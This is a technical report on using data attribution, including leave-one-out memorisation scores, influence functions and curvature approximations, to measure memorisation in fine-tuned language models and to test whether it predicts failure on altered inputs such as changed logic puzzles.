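# Using Data Attribution to Measure Memorisation and Predict Robustness in Fine-Tuned Language Models

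## What memorisation, attribution and robustness mean here

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to one of a model's outputs. Memorisation means storing particular training examples rather than learning a pattern that many examples share. Robustness is how well a model's accuracy holds when its inputs change. All three are relevant to whether a language model that developers have trained further on a small dataset gets a correct answer from a general method or from a stored example that happens to match.

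A logic puzzle shows the difference. On an island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is one. If Jacob is a knight, his remark is true, so Oliver is a knight too. If Jacob is a knave, his remark is false, so the two men have different roles and Oliver is still a knight. Oliver is therefore telling the truth, and Jacob is a knave. If one word is changed so that Oliver calls Jacob a knight, the same reasoning shows that both men are knights. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained language models on sets of such puzzles, usually 1,000 at a time. The models came close to perfect accuracy on the easier training sets, yet often failed when a single statement changed. They also improved on puzzles they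 had never seen, so they were learning as well as memorising.

The proposal is that developers can measure how far a model's answer depends on a few stored training examples, and treat heavy dependence as a warning that the model will fail when the problem changes. A warning based on the fine-tuning data would be useful because developers have that data but cannot foresee every variant of a problem that users will bring. Whether it would be reliable is an open question. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?* (2024), small changes to the prompt sharply reduced accuracy on training examples that the model had rarely solved before memorising them. However, *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with a setting that controls how much the model memorises, and reports no clear evidence that the setting affects robustness.

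### Training, fine-tuning and data attribution

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, of which there may be billions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the training text. For a single token the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training takes a small step the other way:

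new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

An epoch is one pass through the dataset. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, starting from a model that has already had its general training (pretraining). Because the dataset is small, fine-tuning often runs for many epochs. Xie and colleagues reported most of their results for Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, after up to 50 epochs, which means it had been trained on each puzzle up to 50 times.

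Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. The common alternative that needs fewer resources is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) writes the change added to each chosen weight matrix as ΔW = BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. For attribution, this means that removing an example from the fine-tuning data can change only B and A. Anything the model learned about that example in pretraining stays in the frozen weights.

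Training accuracy is the share of training examples that the model gets right, and test accuracy is the share it gets right among examples kept out of training. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, is a finer measure. A model that gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 on that answer. At a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1, and the minimum is 1. Accuracy on a maths problem usually depends on the final answer alone, while perplexity depends on every word of one reference solution, so one can change without a matching change in the other. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on 10,000 maths problems and found that perplexity on test solutions rose markedly as training went on, without a matching fall in test accuracy.

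Data attribution starts from a counterfactual question about the training set. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* frames it as how the trained weights, and therefore the model's outputs, would change if developers added another copy of one training example. Retraining with the altered dataset would answer the question directly but would take a great deal of compute. An influence function estimates the answer without retraining, using gradients and the curvature of the loss.

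### Four meanings of "memorised"

Researchers concerned with privacy and copyright mostly test for verbatim recall. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token prefix in the training data and the model, given that prefix and always picking the most probable next token, reproduces the string exactly. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with the right digits, the number is extractable.

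Extracting a string from a model is strong evidence that the model stored it if the string is long and unpredictable, but weak evidence if the string is predictable. Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-2 prompts from the training data of GPT-Neo, a model family trained on different data. GPT-2 still completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases.

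A failed extraction is also weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text. The largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of the sampled sequences when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore treats extraction as an undercount of memorisation. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) reports that text placed before a 32-token prefix can noticeably change the result, and that this effect shrinks as the prefix grows to 128 tokens.

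Extraction is also a poor measure of memorisation for some fine-tuning tasks. In *Exploring Memorization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) prompted fine-tuned models with the beginnings of training inputs and ran a plagiarism detector over the outputs, counting paraphrases and condensed versions as well as exact copies. A model fine-tuned to summarise news reproduced training material in 22.3% of cases, up from 14.0% before fine-tuning. For sentiment classification the rate was 0.8% both before and after. But these rates only cover the text of the inputs, so a classifier that had stored the label of every training review could score just as low. A stored label is much closer to what goes wrong in the Oliver and Jacob puzzle. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same prefix test and gives the leave-one-out definition described below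 as an alternative.

A second approach is to look for low perplexity on the training answers. *Unveiling Over-Memorization* uses this as an indicator, on the reasoning that an over-memorised model tends to reproduce the solution path from its training data and to give high perplexity to other valid paths. The measurement needs only the finished model and the training set, but it cannot separate a stored answer from an easy one. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the example of counting from 1 to 1,000, which a model can do without having trained on that exact string. They also trained models on artificial languages with known grammars and counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below 0.2. At the point of best test performance, no strings met that threshold in an unpredictable language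 and nearly all did in a predictable one, and no single threshold worked for both.

The leave-one-out memorisation score deals with easy answers by subtracting what the model would have managed anyway. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it for a training example i as

mem(i) = P(correct on i | trained with i) − P(correct on i | trained without i)

The probabilities run over the chance elements of training, such as the random starting weights. Suppose that a fine-tuned model solves two of its training puzzles equally often:

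- Puzzle A: 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03
- Puzzle B: 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78

The finished model alone doesn't reveal the difference between the puzzles, because both get 0.98. The subtraction shows that the model would have solved puzzle A without training on it, while its success on puzzle B came almost entirely from having puzzle B in the dataset. Memorisation is different from overfitting, a distinction that Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) emphasise in *SoK*. Overfitting is an average gap between performance on training data and on unseen data, so it cannot identify which examples the model memorised.

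Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried the definition over to text:

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures performance on x, in their case as the share of tokens predicted correctly. They trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the data, so each document was in the training data of only some models, and they could use the same set of models for every document. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the same formula, which remains the standard definition of counterfactual memorisation.

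Near-duplicates can lower a document's score. A model that trains without one copy may still train on the others, which keeps the "without" term high. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the score and the number of near-duplicates, among documents that had any. Formulaic stock-market notices scored about 0.04, while a news report printed in capitals scored 0.65. In a fine-tuning set full of reworded copies of the same problem, each copy could therefore score near zero even though the model had stored the answer they share.

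Difficulty matters as well. If a model cannot learn an example even by training on it, the score is again low. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023), in *Memorisation Cartography*, therefore report the two terms separately. They trained 40 translation models for each language pair, each on half of the data, and recorded the average probability that the models gave to the reference translation. These are five of their English–Dutch sentence pairs, with the difference worked out in the last column:

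| Sentence pair from Dankers and colleagues | Trained with it | Trained without it | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to word for word | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Translation leaves something out | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Translation adds something | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Translation contains an error | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Loose paraphrase | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The loose paraphrase has the lowest score of the five because the models never learned it well, not because they had a general method for it.

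The right baseline to subtract is also debatable. A model's loss on a string outside its training set typically falls at first, as the model learns the language, and later rises as it begins to memorise other strings. Ghosh and colleagues propose comparing the training loss with the lowest point of that curve, a stricter test that they call contextual memorisation. The choice of definition can reverse the findings. In one experiment, they tracked three strings of different frequency while training Mistral-7B. The fixed loss threshold marked the most frequent string as memorised first, at epoch 6, and the rarest last, at epoch 12. The counterfactual and contextual definitions both gave the opposite order.

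The remaining meaning of "memorised" is failure on altered versions. Xie and colleagues call a puzzle memorised when the model solves it but cannot solve a slightly changed version. Their consistency ratio is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after alteration. This measure is the closest to what a user would notice, and it requires no retraining. But a model can fail an altered puzzle for reasons other than having stored the original. When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, and they suspect the cause was a general association between knights and honesty. Defining memorisation as failure on altered inputs also makes it circular to claim that memorisation predicts such failure, so testing the proposal needs a measure of memorisation that does not use altered inputs.

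Of the four measures, only the leave-one-out score directly concerns attribution, because only it compares the results of training with and without a particular example. Extraction and perplexity describe the finished model, and failure on altered versions describes its response to new inputs. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) explains that an extraction test measures whether a model can reproduce an example after training on it, and assumes that the model could not have done so otherwise. That assumption is reasonable for a long and complex string, but much less so for a short one, such as a one-word answer to a puzzle.

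Lesci and colleagues also point out that researchers usually estimate the leave-one-out score by averaging over many training runs, which gives a result for a kind of model and a training procedure. A developer normally wants to know about the particular fine-tuned model they have.

Different papers use "memorisation score" for different things. Xie and colleagues use it for a figure that combines accuracy with failure on altered puzzles. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses it for the share of tokens in a model's continuation that match the training text. "Self-influence" also has more than one meaning. Feldman and Zhang use it for the exact leave-one-out effect, but in work on large models it usually means an influence-function estimate of that effect. In the rest of this report, "memorisation score" means only the leave-one-out effect, and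 "self-influence" means the influence-function estimate of it.

### Memorised examples and answers that rely on them

Whether a model memorised a training example is one question. Whether its answer to a new input relies on memorised examples is another, and the proposed warning depends on the second. Feldman and Zhang connect the two by letting the test input differ from the training example:

infl(i → j) = P(correct on j | trained with i) − P(correct on j | trained without i)

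When j is the training example i itself, the formula gives the memorisation score. When j is a new input, the formula gives the effect of i on the model's answer to j. Reliance describes whether a handful of training examples account for most of the effect on a single answer, or thousands contribute a little each.

A model can memorise many training examples but seldom rely on them when it classifies new ones. Feldman and Zhang trained image classifiers on the ImageNet dataset and found that about 32% of training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. They then searched for pairs in which a memorised training image (a score of at least 0.25) raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs, which involved only 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the total. Of those test images, 1,298 depended strongly on just one training image.

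Zhang and colleagues found much the same in text. A typical validation document received almost no influence from any single training document. Strong influence generally required a high memorisation score, but a high score did not guarantee it. A training document's largest influence on any validation document dropped markedly at scores above about 0.4. The researchers suggest that many of the most memorised documents are poor-quality text that would not help to predict other documents. In one of their examples, a training article had an exact copy in the validation set, and its influence on the copy equalled its memorisation score of 0.378. In another, a report of a turkey recall had a memorisation score of 0.21 but an influence of only 0.04 on another outlet's report of the same recall.

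These results come from image classifiers and small language models trained from scratch. For pretrained language models of up to 52 billion parameters, Anthropic found an intermediate pattern. A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the estimated influence on an output, but any one sequence's influence was much smaller than the information in a typical sentence. Anthropic left fine-tuned models for later work. The pattern may well differ in those models, because a fine-tuning set can contain just a thousand examples, while a pretraining set contains billions of words.

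The sign of an influence matters as much as its size. Suppose a model has stored the answer "Oliver is a knight, Jacob is a knave" and repeats it after a change to Oliver's statement has made it wrong. Training on the original puzzle has then made the correct answer to the altered puzzle less likely, which is a negative influence, and the model's wrong answer more likely, which is a positive one. An investigator who attributes only correct answers and looks only for examples that helped would miss the puzzle that caused the mistake.

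### Rewording, changed problems and shifts of distribution

"Altered input" and "robustness" also cover several things that need different tests. Rewording leaves the problem and its answer unchanged. Xie and colleagues reworded puzzles by giving the characters rare names such as Zephyr and Elowen, replacing knights and knaves with saints and sinners, and reordering the statements. A model that fails after such a change probably depends on surface wording, but one that passes may still have memorised the puzzle, because the stored answer remains correct.

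Xie and colleagues wrote a program that changes the puzzle itself, so that repeating the stored answer is always a mistake. It replaces one statement, or part of one, and keeps the result only if the new puzzle has exactly one solution and that solution differs from the original one. Their fine-tuned models did worse under changes of this kind than under most rewordings, as one would expect if the models could recognise a familiar puzzle in new language but had partly stored its answer.

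A distribution shift changes the whole population of inputs, as when a model trained on three-person puzzles is tested on eight-person ones. The new puzzles have no originals to pair with, so a consistency ratio does not apply, and we have to compare accuracy on the two populations instead. Accuracy may drop simply because the new puzzles are harder. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on puzzles of one size generally raised its accuracy on other sizes. Fine-tuning can therefore improve a model's results on unfamiliar sizes and still leave it prone to fail when one statement changes in a puzzle it has already solved.

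## Computing influence scores for a fine-tuned model

Measuring leave-one-out effects directly for 3,000 fine-tuning examples would take 3,000 training runs, one without each example, and several times as many to average out random variation between runs. An influence function estimates the same effects from one trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The method works out how the trained weights would shift if one example counted for slightly more or less in the loss, then extrapolates to removing the example.

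### Deriving the formula

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with weights θ, and suppose that training on n examples finds the weights θ* with the lowest average loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the formula by adding a term to the training objective:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

When ε is 0, this is ordinary training. Example z already has a share of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n cancels that share and removes the example. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every ε

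(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The first term changes only because the weights move, and contributes H × dθ/dε. The second contributes ∇L(z, θ*). The result is

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. Multiplying the gradient of the loss on z by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ gives the distance the weights move before the gradient from the rest of the training data balances the gradient from z. The minus sign is there because giving z more importance moves the weights in a direction that reduces the loss on z.

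A query z′ is an input paired with an answer whose loss we want to explain. Multiplying the shift in the weights by the query's gradient gives the change in its loss, and putting in ε = −1/n gives the effect of removal:

(loss on z′ without z) − (loss on z′ with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The symbol ᵀ means multiplying the two lists of numbers on either side entry by entry and adding up the products. A positive score means removing z would raise the loss on the query, so z helped the model give that answer. A negative score means z made the answer less likely. Some papers report the derivative with respect to ε instead, which reverses the sign, and many drop the constant 1/n.

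Self-influence is the case in which the query is the training example itself:

self-influence(z) = (1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Self-influence is the estimated rise in an example's own loss if the developer had left it out of training. At a true minimum it cannot be negative. *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) notes that researchers commonly use it to find mislabelled examples, which a model can usually fit only by memorising them. Unlike the memorisation score, self-influence measures loss instead of accuracy, because accuracy jumps between right and wrong and has no useful gradient. It also describes one trained model, while the memorisation score averages over many.

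The choice of query matters for the altered puzzle in which Oliver calls Jacob a knight. One query can pair the puzzle with the correct answer, that both men are knights, and another with the stored answer, that Jacob is a knave. Sindlinger and colleagues subtract one score from the other:

contrast(z) = influence of z on the right answer − influence of z on the wrong answer

If the model is repeating the stored answer, the original puzzle should have a strongly negative contrast. The subtraction removes much of what the two queries share, such as the vocabulary of knights and knaves.

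Loss is a poor query when the model writes a long solution and only the final answer counts. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi et al., 2026) presents an open-source attribution library that can use rewards instead. The developer samples several solutions to the same prompt and gives each a reward. The library then computes the gradient that reinforcement learning would use to make the better solutions more likely, and this gradient replaces ∇L(z′).

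### A regression worked by hand

We can test how good the estimate is on a model with one weight, y = θx, fitted to four points with x = (1, 1, 1, 3) and y = (1, 1, 1, 6), using half the squared error as the loss. The best weight is Σxy / Σx² = 21/12 = 1.75. Without the last point it would be 1, so the prediction at x = 3 would fall by 2.25, from 5.25 to 3.

For the influence estimate, the gradient of the last point's loss is (5.25 − 6) × 3 = −2.25, and the curvature of the summed loss is Σx² = 12. (Using the sum instead of the average absorbs the factor 1/n.) The estimated shift in the weight is −2.25/12 = −0.1875, which changes the prediction at x = 3 by only 0.5625. The true change is four times as large. For the first point, the same method is nearly exact:

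| | First point (1, 1) | Last point (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model's error | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Estimated change in its prediction | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |
| Actual change in its prediction | 0.068 | 2.25 |
| Self-influence (estimated rise in its loss) | 0.047 | 0.422 |
| Actual rise in its loss | 0.053 | 4.219 |

The model has the same error on both points, but self-influence correctly ranks the last one higher. Its score for that point is nine times the other's, but the true ratio is about 79.

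The error arises because the influence function divides by the total curvature of 12. The last point supplies 9 of this, so removing it leaves a curvature of 3, and the estimate is too small by a factor of 12/3 = 4. Statisticians call the point's share of the curvature, here 9/12, its leverage h. A standard result for linear regression is that the exact change equals the influence estimate divided by (1 − h). *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) uses this result and proves that the uncorrected estimate can therefore pick the wrong point as the most influential, even when the estimates correlate well with the true effects overall.

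*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) gives the usual reason for trusting the first-order estimate, which is that removing one point from a large dataset is a small change. The regression shows that removal is a small change for a point that resembles many others, but a large one for a point that alone determines some part of the model. These are the points a model has to memorise, so the estimate understates the effect of removal most where memorisation is strongest.

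Duplicates make the understatement worse. Suppose the last point appears twice. Removing one copy changes the prediction at x = 3 by only 0.32, because the other copy keeps the fitted line almost where it was, but removing both changes it by 2.57. The two influence estimates add up to 0.37, about a seventh of the true joint effect.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply the 1/(1 − h) correction more widely. They trained logistic regression classifiers on features of images, sounds and emails, then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples. Ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal, while the rescaled estimates were close to the true effects and took almost no extra computation. In one test, they added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the training set, such as a car labelled as a truck, and estimated how removing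 it would change the prediction for that image. The ordinary influence function again underestimated the effect. The gap was widest when the model had many weights relative to its training examples, and it closed under strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

A language model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples has far more weights than examples, so self-influence probably understates the leave-one-out effect there too. These experiments used much simpler models, so it is unclear by how much. Self-influence is safer to use for ranking examples than for estimating the size of the effect.

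### When training stops short of a minimum

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, which fine-tuning seldom does. The Hessian of a neural network may also have directions of zero curvature, in which case it has no inverse, or of negative curvature, for which the inverse gives the wrong sign. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) replaces H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is computed by treating the model's outputs as a linear function of its weights and so never has negative curvature. Adding the damping constant λ to the curvature in every direction guarantees that the inverse exists.

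With this replacement, the score now approximates how the weights would move if z were given more importance, while penalties kept both the weights and the model's outputs on the training data close to their current values. This effect is more local than that of retraining from the base model without z. Grosse and colleagues expect the score to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

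Damping also affects memorised examples more than others. Suppose the curvature is 100 in a direction that many examples share and 1 in a direction that matters for only one example. Damping of λ = 10 raises these to 110 and 11, so the first direction contributes 9% less to an influence score and the second 91% less. Anyone comparing self-influence across models should therefore keep the damping rule fixed and check whether the ranking changes with λ.

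A more serious problem is that self-influence can shrink after many epochs, even for memorised examples. If the answer is a single token to which the model gives probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is −(1 − p). As p rises from 0.5 to 0.98, the slope shrinks from 0.5 to 0.02. The gradient enters self-influence twice, so self-influence falls by a factor of 625 if everything else is unchanged. The curvature also shrinks, which offsets part of this fall, but damping limits the offset. In a model trained for 50 epochs, like those of Xie and colleagues, a perfectly memorised puzzle could have a self-influence near zero at the final checkpoint (the last saved copy of the weights).

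Using earlier checkpoints reduces this problem. TracIn adds up the product of the two gradients over training, weighted by the learning rate. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang et al., 2024) averages the scores from every epoch, because a score's accuracy varies with how closely the model has fitted the data at that point.

### Approximating the curvature

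Even the small adapter described earlier, with 65,536 parameters for one weight matrix, has a Hessian with 4.3 billion entries. The Hessian for all the weights of a large model would be too large to store or invert. Older work avoided forming the Hessian by using an iterative method called LiSSA. Each step of LiSSA takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and an accurate answer often requires thousands of steps.

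The alternative that needs the least compute is to leave out the curvature and use the plain product of the two gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues call their version GradSim. This method treats every direction in weight space as equally easy to move in, so features that all the examples share, such as the answer format, can dominate the scores.

TrackStar estimates curvature from gradients. It compresses them, then makes one pass over the training data to measure how strongly the compressed gradients vary together, and scales down the directions they share. It can also include query gradients in this estimate, which reduces the weight of components that most queries share.

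K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) works one weight matrix at a time and ignores interactions between layers. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two lists of numbers: the layer's inputs and the slopes of the loss with respect to its outputs. K-FAC assumes that the two vary independently. It then needs only one table of how the inputs vary together (A) and one of how the output slopes do (S), and it can invert them separately:

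H⁻¹ applied to a gradient matrix V ≈ S⁻¹ V A⁻¹

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries, while A and S together have 34 million. Estimating A and S takes one pass over the training data. The output slopes must be computed using tokens sampled from the model's predictions. Using the actual training tokens gives a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which approximates the curvature less closely.

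EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one, which requires another pass over the data. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster. In a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues, K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked examples almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97, so the extra pass may not be worthwhile.

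The order of the calculation also affects how much computation it takes. To explain a few answers, a developer applies the inverse curvature once to each query's gradient, then takes the dot product of the result with every training gradient. For self-influence, each training example is its own query, and its score is the squared length of its gradient after multiplication by H^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the curvature. One pass over the dataset therefore gives the self-influence of every example.

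Many implementations, including TrackStar by default, scale each gradient to length one so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate the ranking. Scaling makes self-influence scores useless, because every example then scores exactly 1. Sindlinger and colleagues also blame scaling for the many very short texts, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", among the top results for factual queries. Without scaling, long examples tend to score higher because their gradients add up over more tokens, so it makes sense to compare self-influence among examples of similar length.

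### Compression, layers and adapters

A gradient has one entry per trained weight. If all of Llama3-8B's weights are trained, each example's gradient takes about 32 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, or 96 terabytes for 3,000 examples. If the developer instead fine-tuned with a rank-8 adapter on every weight matrix in the model's layers, only about 21 million weights are trained, and the total falls to about 250 gigabytes.

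Computing influence scores for a model fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) requires only the adapter's gradients, because the other weights stay frozen. Quirke and colleagues automatically restrict attribution to the adapter when a user loads one. They also suggest training an adapter specifically to reduce the computation attribution needs. This is sensible if the developer will use the model with that adapter. If the developer instead deploys a fully fine-tuned model, the scores would describe a different model, which may have memorised different examples.

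DataInf is another influence method that suits adapters. It replaces the inverse of an average over the training examples with an average of inverses, which has a simple formula. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) point out in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that the error from this approximation shrinks when fewer weights are trained, as is the case with adapters.

Random projection reduces storage further. It multiplies each gradient matrix on both sides by small random matrices, which approximately preserves the products between gradients. With 1,024 numbers stored for each of the 448 matrices in the Llama3-8B adapter, 3,000 gradients take about 5.5 gigabytes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses a newer format called LoRIF, which stores 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. LoRIF's developers have used it on models with 70 billion parameters. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected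 One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) chooses its compression to keep influence scores accurate for queries the developer has not anticipated.

These formats matter most for pretraining corpora. With a few thousand examples, a developer who knows the queries in advance can compute each training gradient, score it and discard it. Bergson supports this method, which avoids both storing the gradients and introducing compression error.

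Researchers disagree about which layers to include. Grosse and colleagues used only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the MLP weights contributed proportionally more to influence estimates. Vitel and Chhabra favour the middle attention layers and reject earlier advice to use the word embeddings at the start of the network.

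The difference may come from the task. Vitel and Chhabra added noise to the training data of language-understanding benchmarks, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, and retrained to see whether accuracy improved. Finding harmful labels this way is similar to finding memorised ones, but very different from tracing a fact to its source. With an adapter, there is little need to choose between layers, because gradients for all the adapted matrices are practical to compute. The developer can keep a separate score for each layer and check whether the ranking depends on any one of them. Vitel and Chhabra also suggest adding up ranks instead of raw scores, so that a layer with large gradients cannot outweigh the others.

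### Accounting for what the base model knew

Two puzzles can have similar gradients before fine-tuning starts, simply because the base model handles their wording in the same way. Wu and colleagues subtract this starting similarity. Their method, Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA), combines the subtraction with averaging over epochs:

DDA score = average over epochs of score(fine-tuned weights) − score(base weights)

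If a training puzzle's score for a query is 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 after each of three epochs, the mean is 0.8. If its score in the base model is 0.5, the DDA score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Wu and colleagues leave out the curvature, so the method requires only gradients and the saved checkpoints. They designed it to trace false statements in a model's summaries back to corrupted training examples, and it beat the other methods they tried on that task.

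Like the memorisation score, DDA subtracts a baseline, but its baseline is a model that has not been fine-tuned. So an example that the model would have learned to solve from the other puzzles can still have a high DDA score.

The method also seems unsuitable for self-influence. If the base model gives the right token a probability of 0.2 and fine-tuning raises it to 0.98, the slope falls from 0.8 to 0.02. Subtracting the base model's self-influence would then give a negative score, and the examples that fine-tuning changed most would tend to have the lowest scores.

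Neither DDA nor the adapter's gradients can reveal whether the model memorised a puzzle during pretraining. Bao and colleagues extend the influence function to reach that data. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to their pretrained values, and they represent this by adding a penalty of strength α on the distance between the two. The influence of a pretraining text z on a query x is then

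∇m(x)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ (H_pt)⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z)

where m is the quantity measured on the query, and the labels ft and pt mark the fine-tuning and pretraining stages. From right to left, the formula converts a change in the pretraining data into a shift in the pretrained weights, then into a shift in the fine-tuned weights, and finally into a change in the answer. To avoid computing gradients for a whole corpus, Bao and colleagues first select texts similar in meaning to the query.

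The formula assumes full fine-tuning and requires access to the pretraining data, which the developers of many open-weight models have not released. Without that data, a low score across the fine-tuning set could mean either that the model used a general method or that it recalled an answer memorised during pretraining.

### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolling methods treat the whole fine-tuning run as one calculation that starts from a weight of 1 on each training example and ends with the loss on a query. They do not assume that training reached a minimum. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines the metagradient as the derivative of that loss with respect to all the example weights, taken through every step of training. The REPLAY algorithm calculates it with about as much compute as the training run.

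*MAGIC* (2025) uses the metagradient to predict the effect of removing any set of training examples. Its predictions apply to the particular model that the developer trained, with its actual order of examples and random seed. One metagradient covers the effects of all training examples on one query, and each further query requires another pass through training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* attempts to handle many queries together.

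Because each query takes about as much computation as a training run, MAGIC is practical for explaining a few answers but not for computing self-influence. Computing self-influence for 3,000 training examples would require 3,000 queries, and the total computation would be comparable to 3,000 training runs, about the same as exact leave-one-out retraining. MAGIC is also a first-order estimate. In the four-point regression, trained until it converged, it would give the same 0.5625 as the influence function. In practice, its estimates come very close to the measured effects of removing random subsets of data, though such tests are weak evidence of its accuracy for a single example with high leverage.

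MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that small changes in the example weights produce small, regular changes in the final model. A developer therefore has to plan for MAGIC before fine-tuning. Bergson includes a suitable training program and can save extra checkpoints so that it repeats less of the calculation.

SOURCE is a compromise between MAGIC and influence functions. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs a handful of checkpoints and a curvature estimate for each segment.

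| Method | Treatment of curvature | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| GradSim | Ignores it | One gradient per example |
| TrackStar | Estimates it from compressed gradients | One further pass over the data |
| K-FAC | Two small tables per weight matrix | One further pass over the data |
| EK-FAC | K-FAC with corrected values | Two further passes over the data |
| SOURCE | An estimate for each segment of training | Repeats the work at each checkpoint |
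| MAGIC | Follows the actual training steps | About one training run per query |

Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, they completed plain gradient products for a 72-billion-parameter model and EK-FAC for a 14-billion-parameter model. Kronfluence, an older library, also ran EK-FAC on a model with 14 billion parameters. *dattri-LLM* (2026) is another recent library for large language models.

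### Learned encoders and concept queries

Some newer methods avoid computing gradients each time they estimate influence. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small text encoder called AirRep to predict influence. They fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples each and recorded its loss on held-out examples. The encoder learned to represent each text as a vector of 384 numbers, so that dot products between the vectors would rank the subsets by how much they lowered that loss. Once trained, AirRep was about 80 times faster than a leading gradient method and used about a fiftieth of the storage.

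Training such an encoder makes little sense for one fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, because a developer could use the same 10,000 runs to estimate the memorisation scores directly. The encoder that Sun and colleagues released works on datasets it was not trained on, so a developer could use it as a quick filter. But it processes only the text, not the developer's model, so it cannot detect whether a particular training run memorised a puzzle. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a similar encoder to imitate the influence rankings given by a chosen model's LoRA gradients. This ties the encoder more closely to that model, but the encoder will also tend to copy the errors in the gradient scores.

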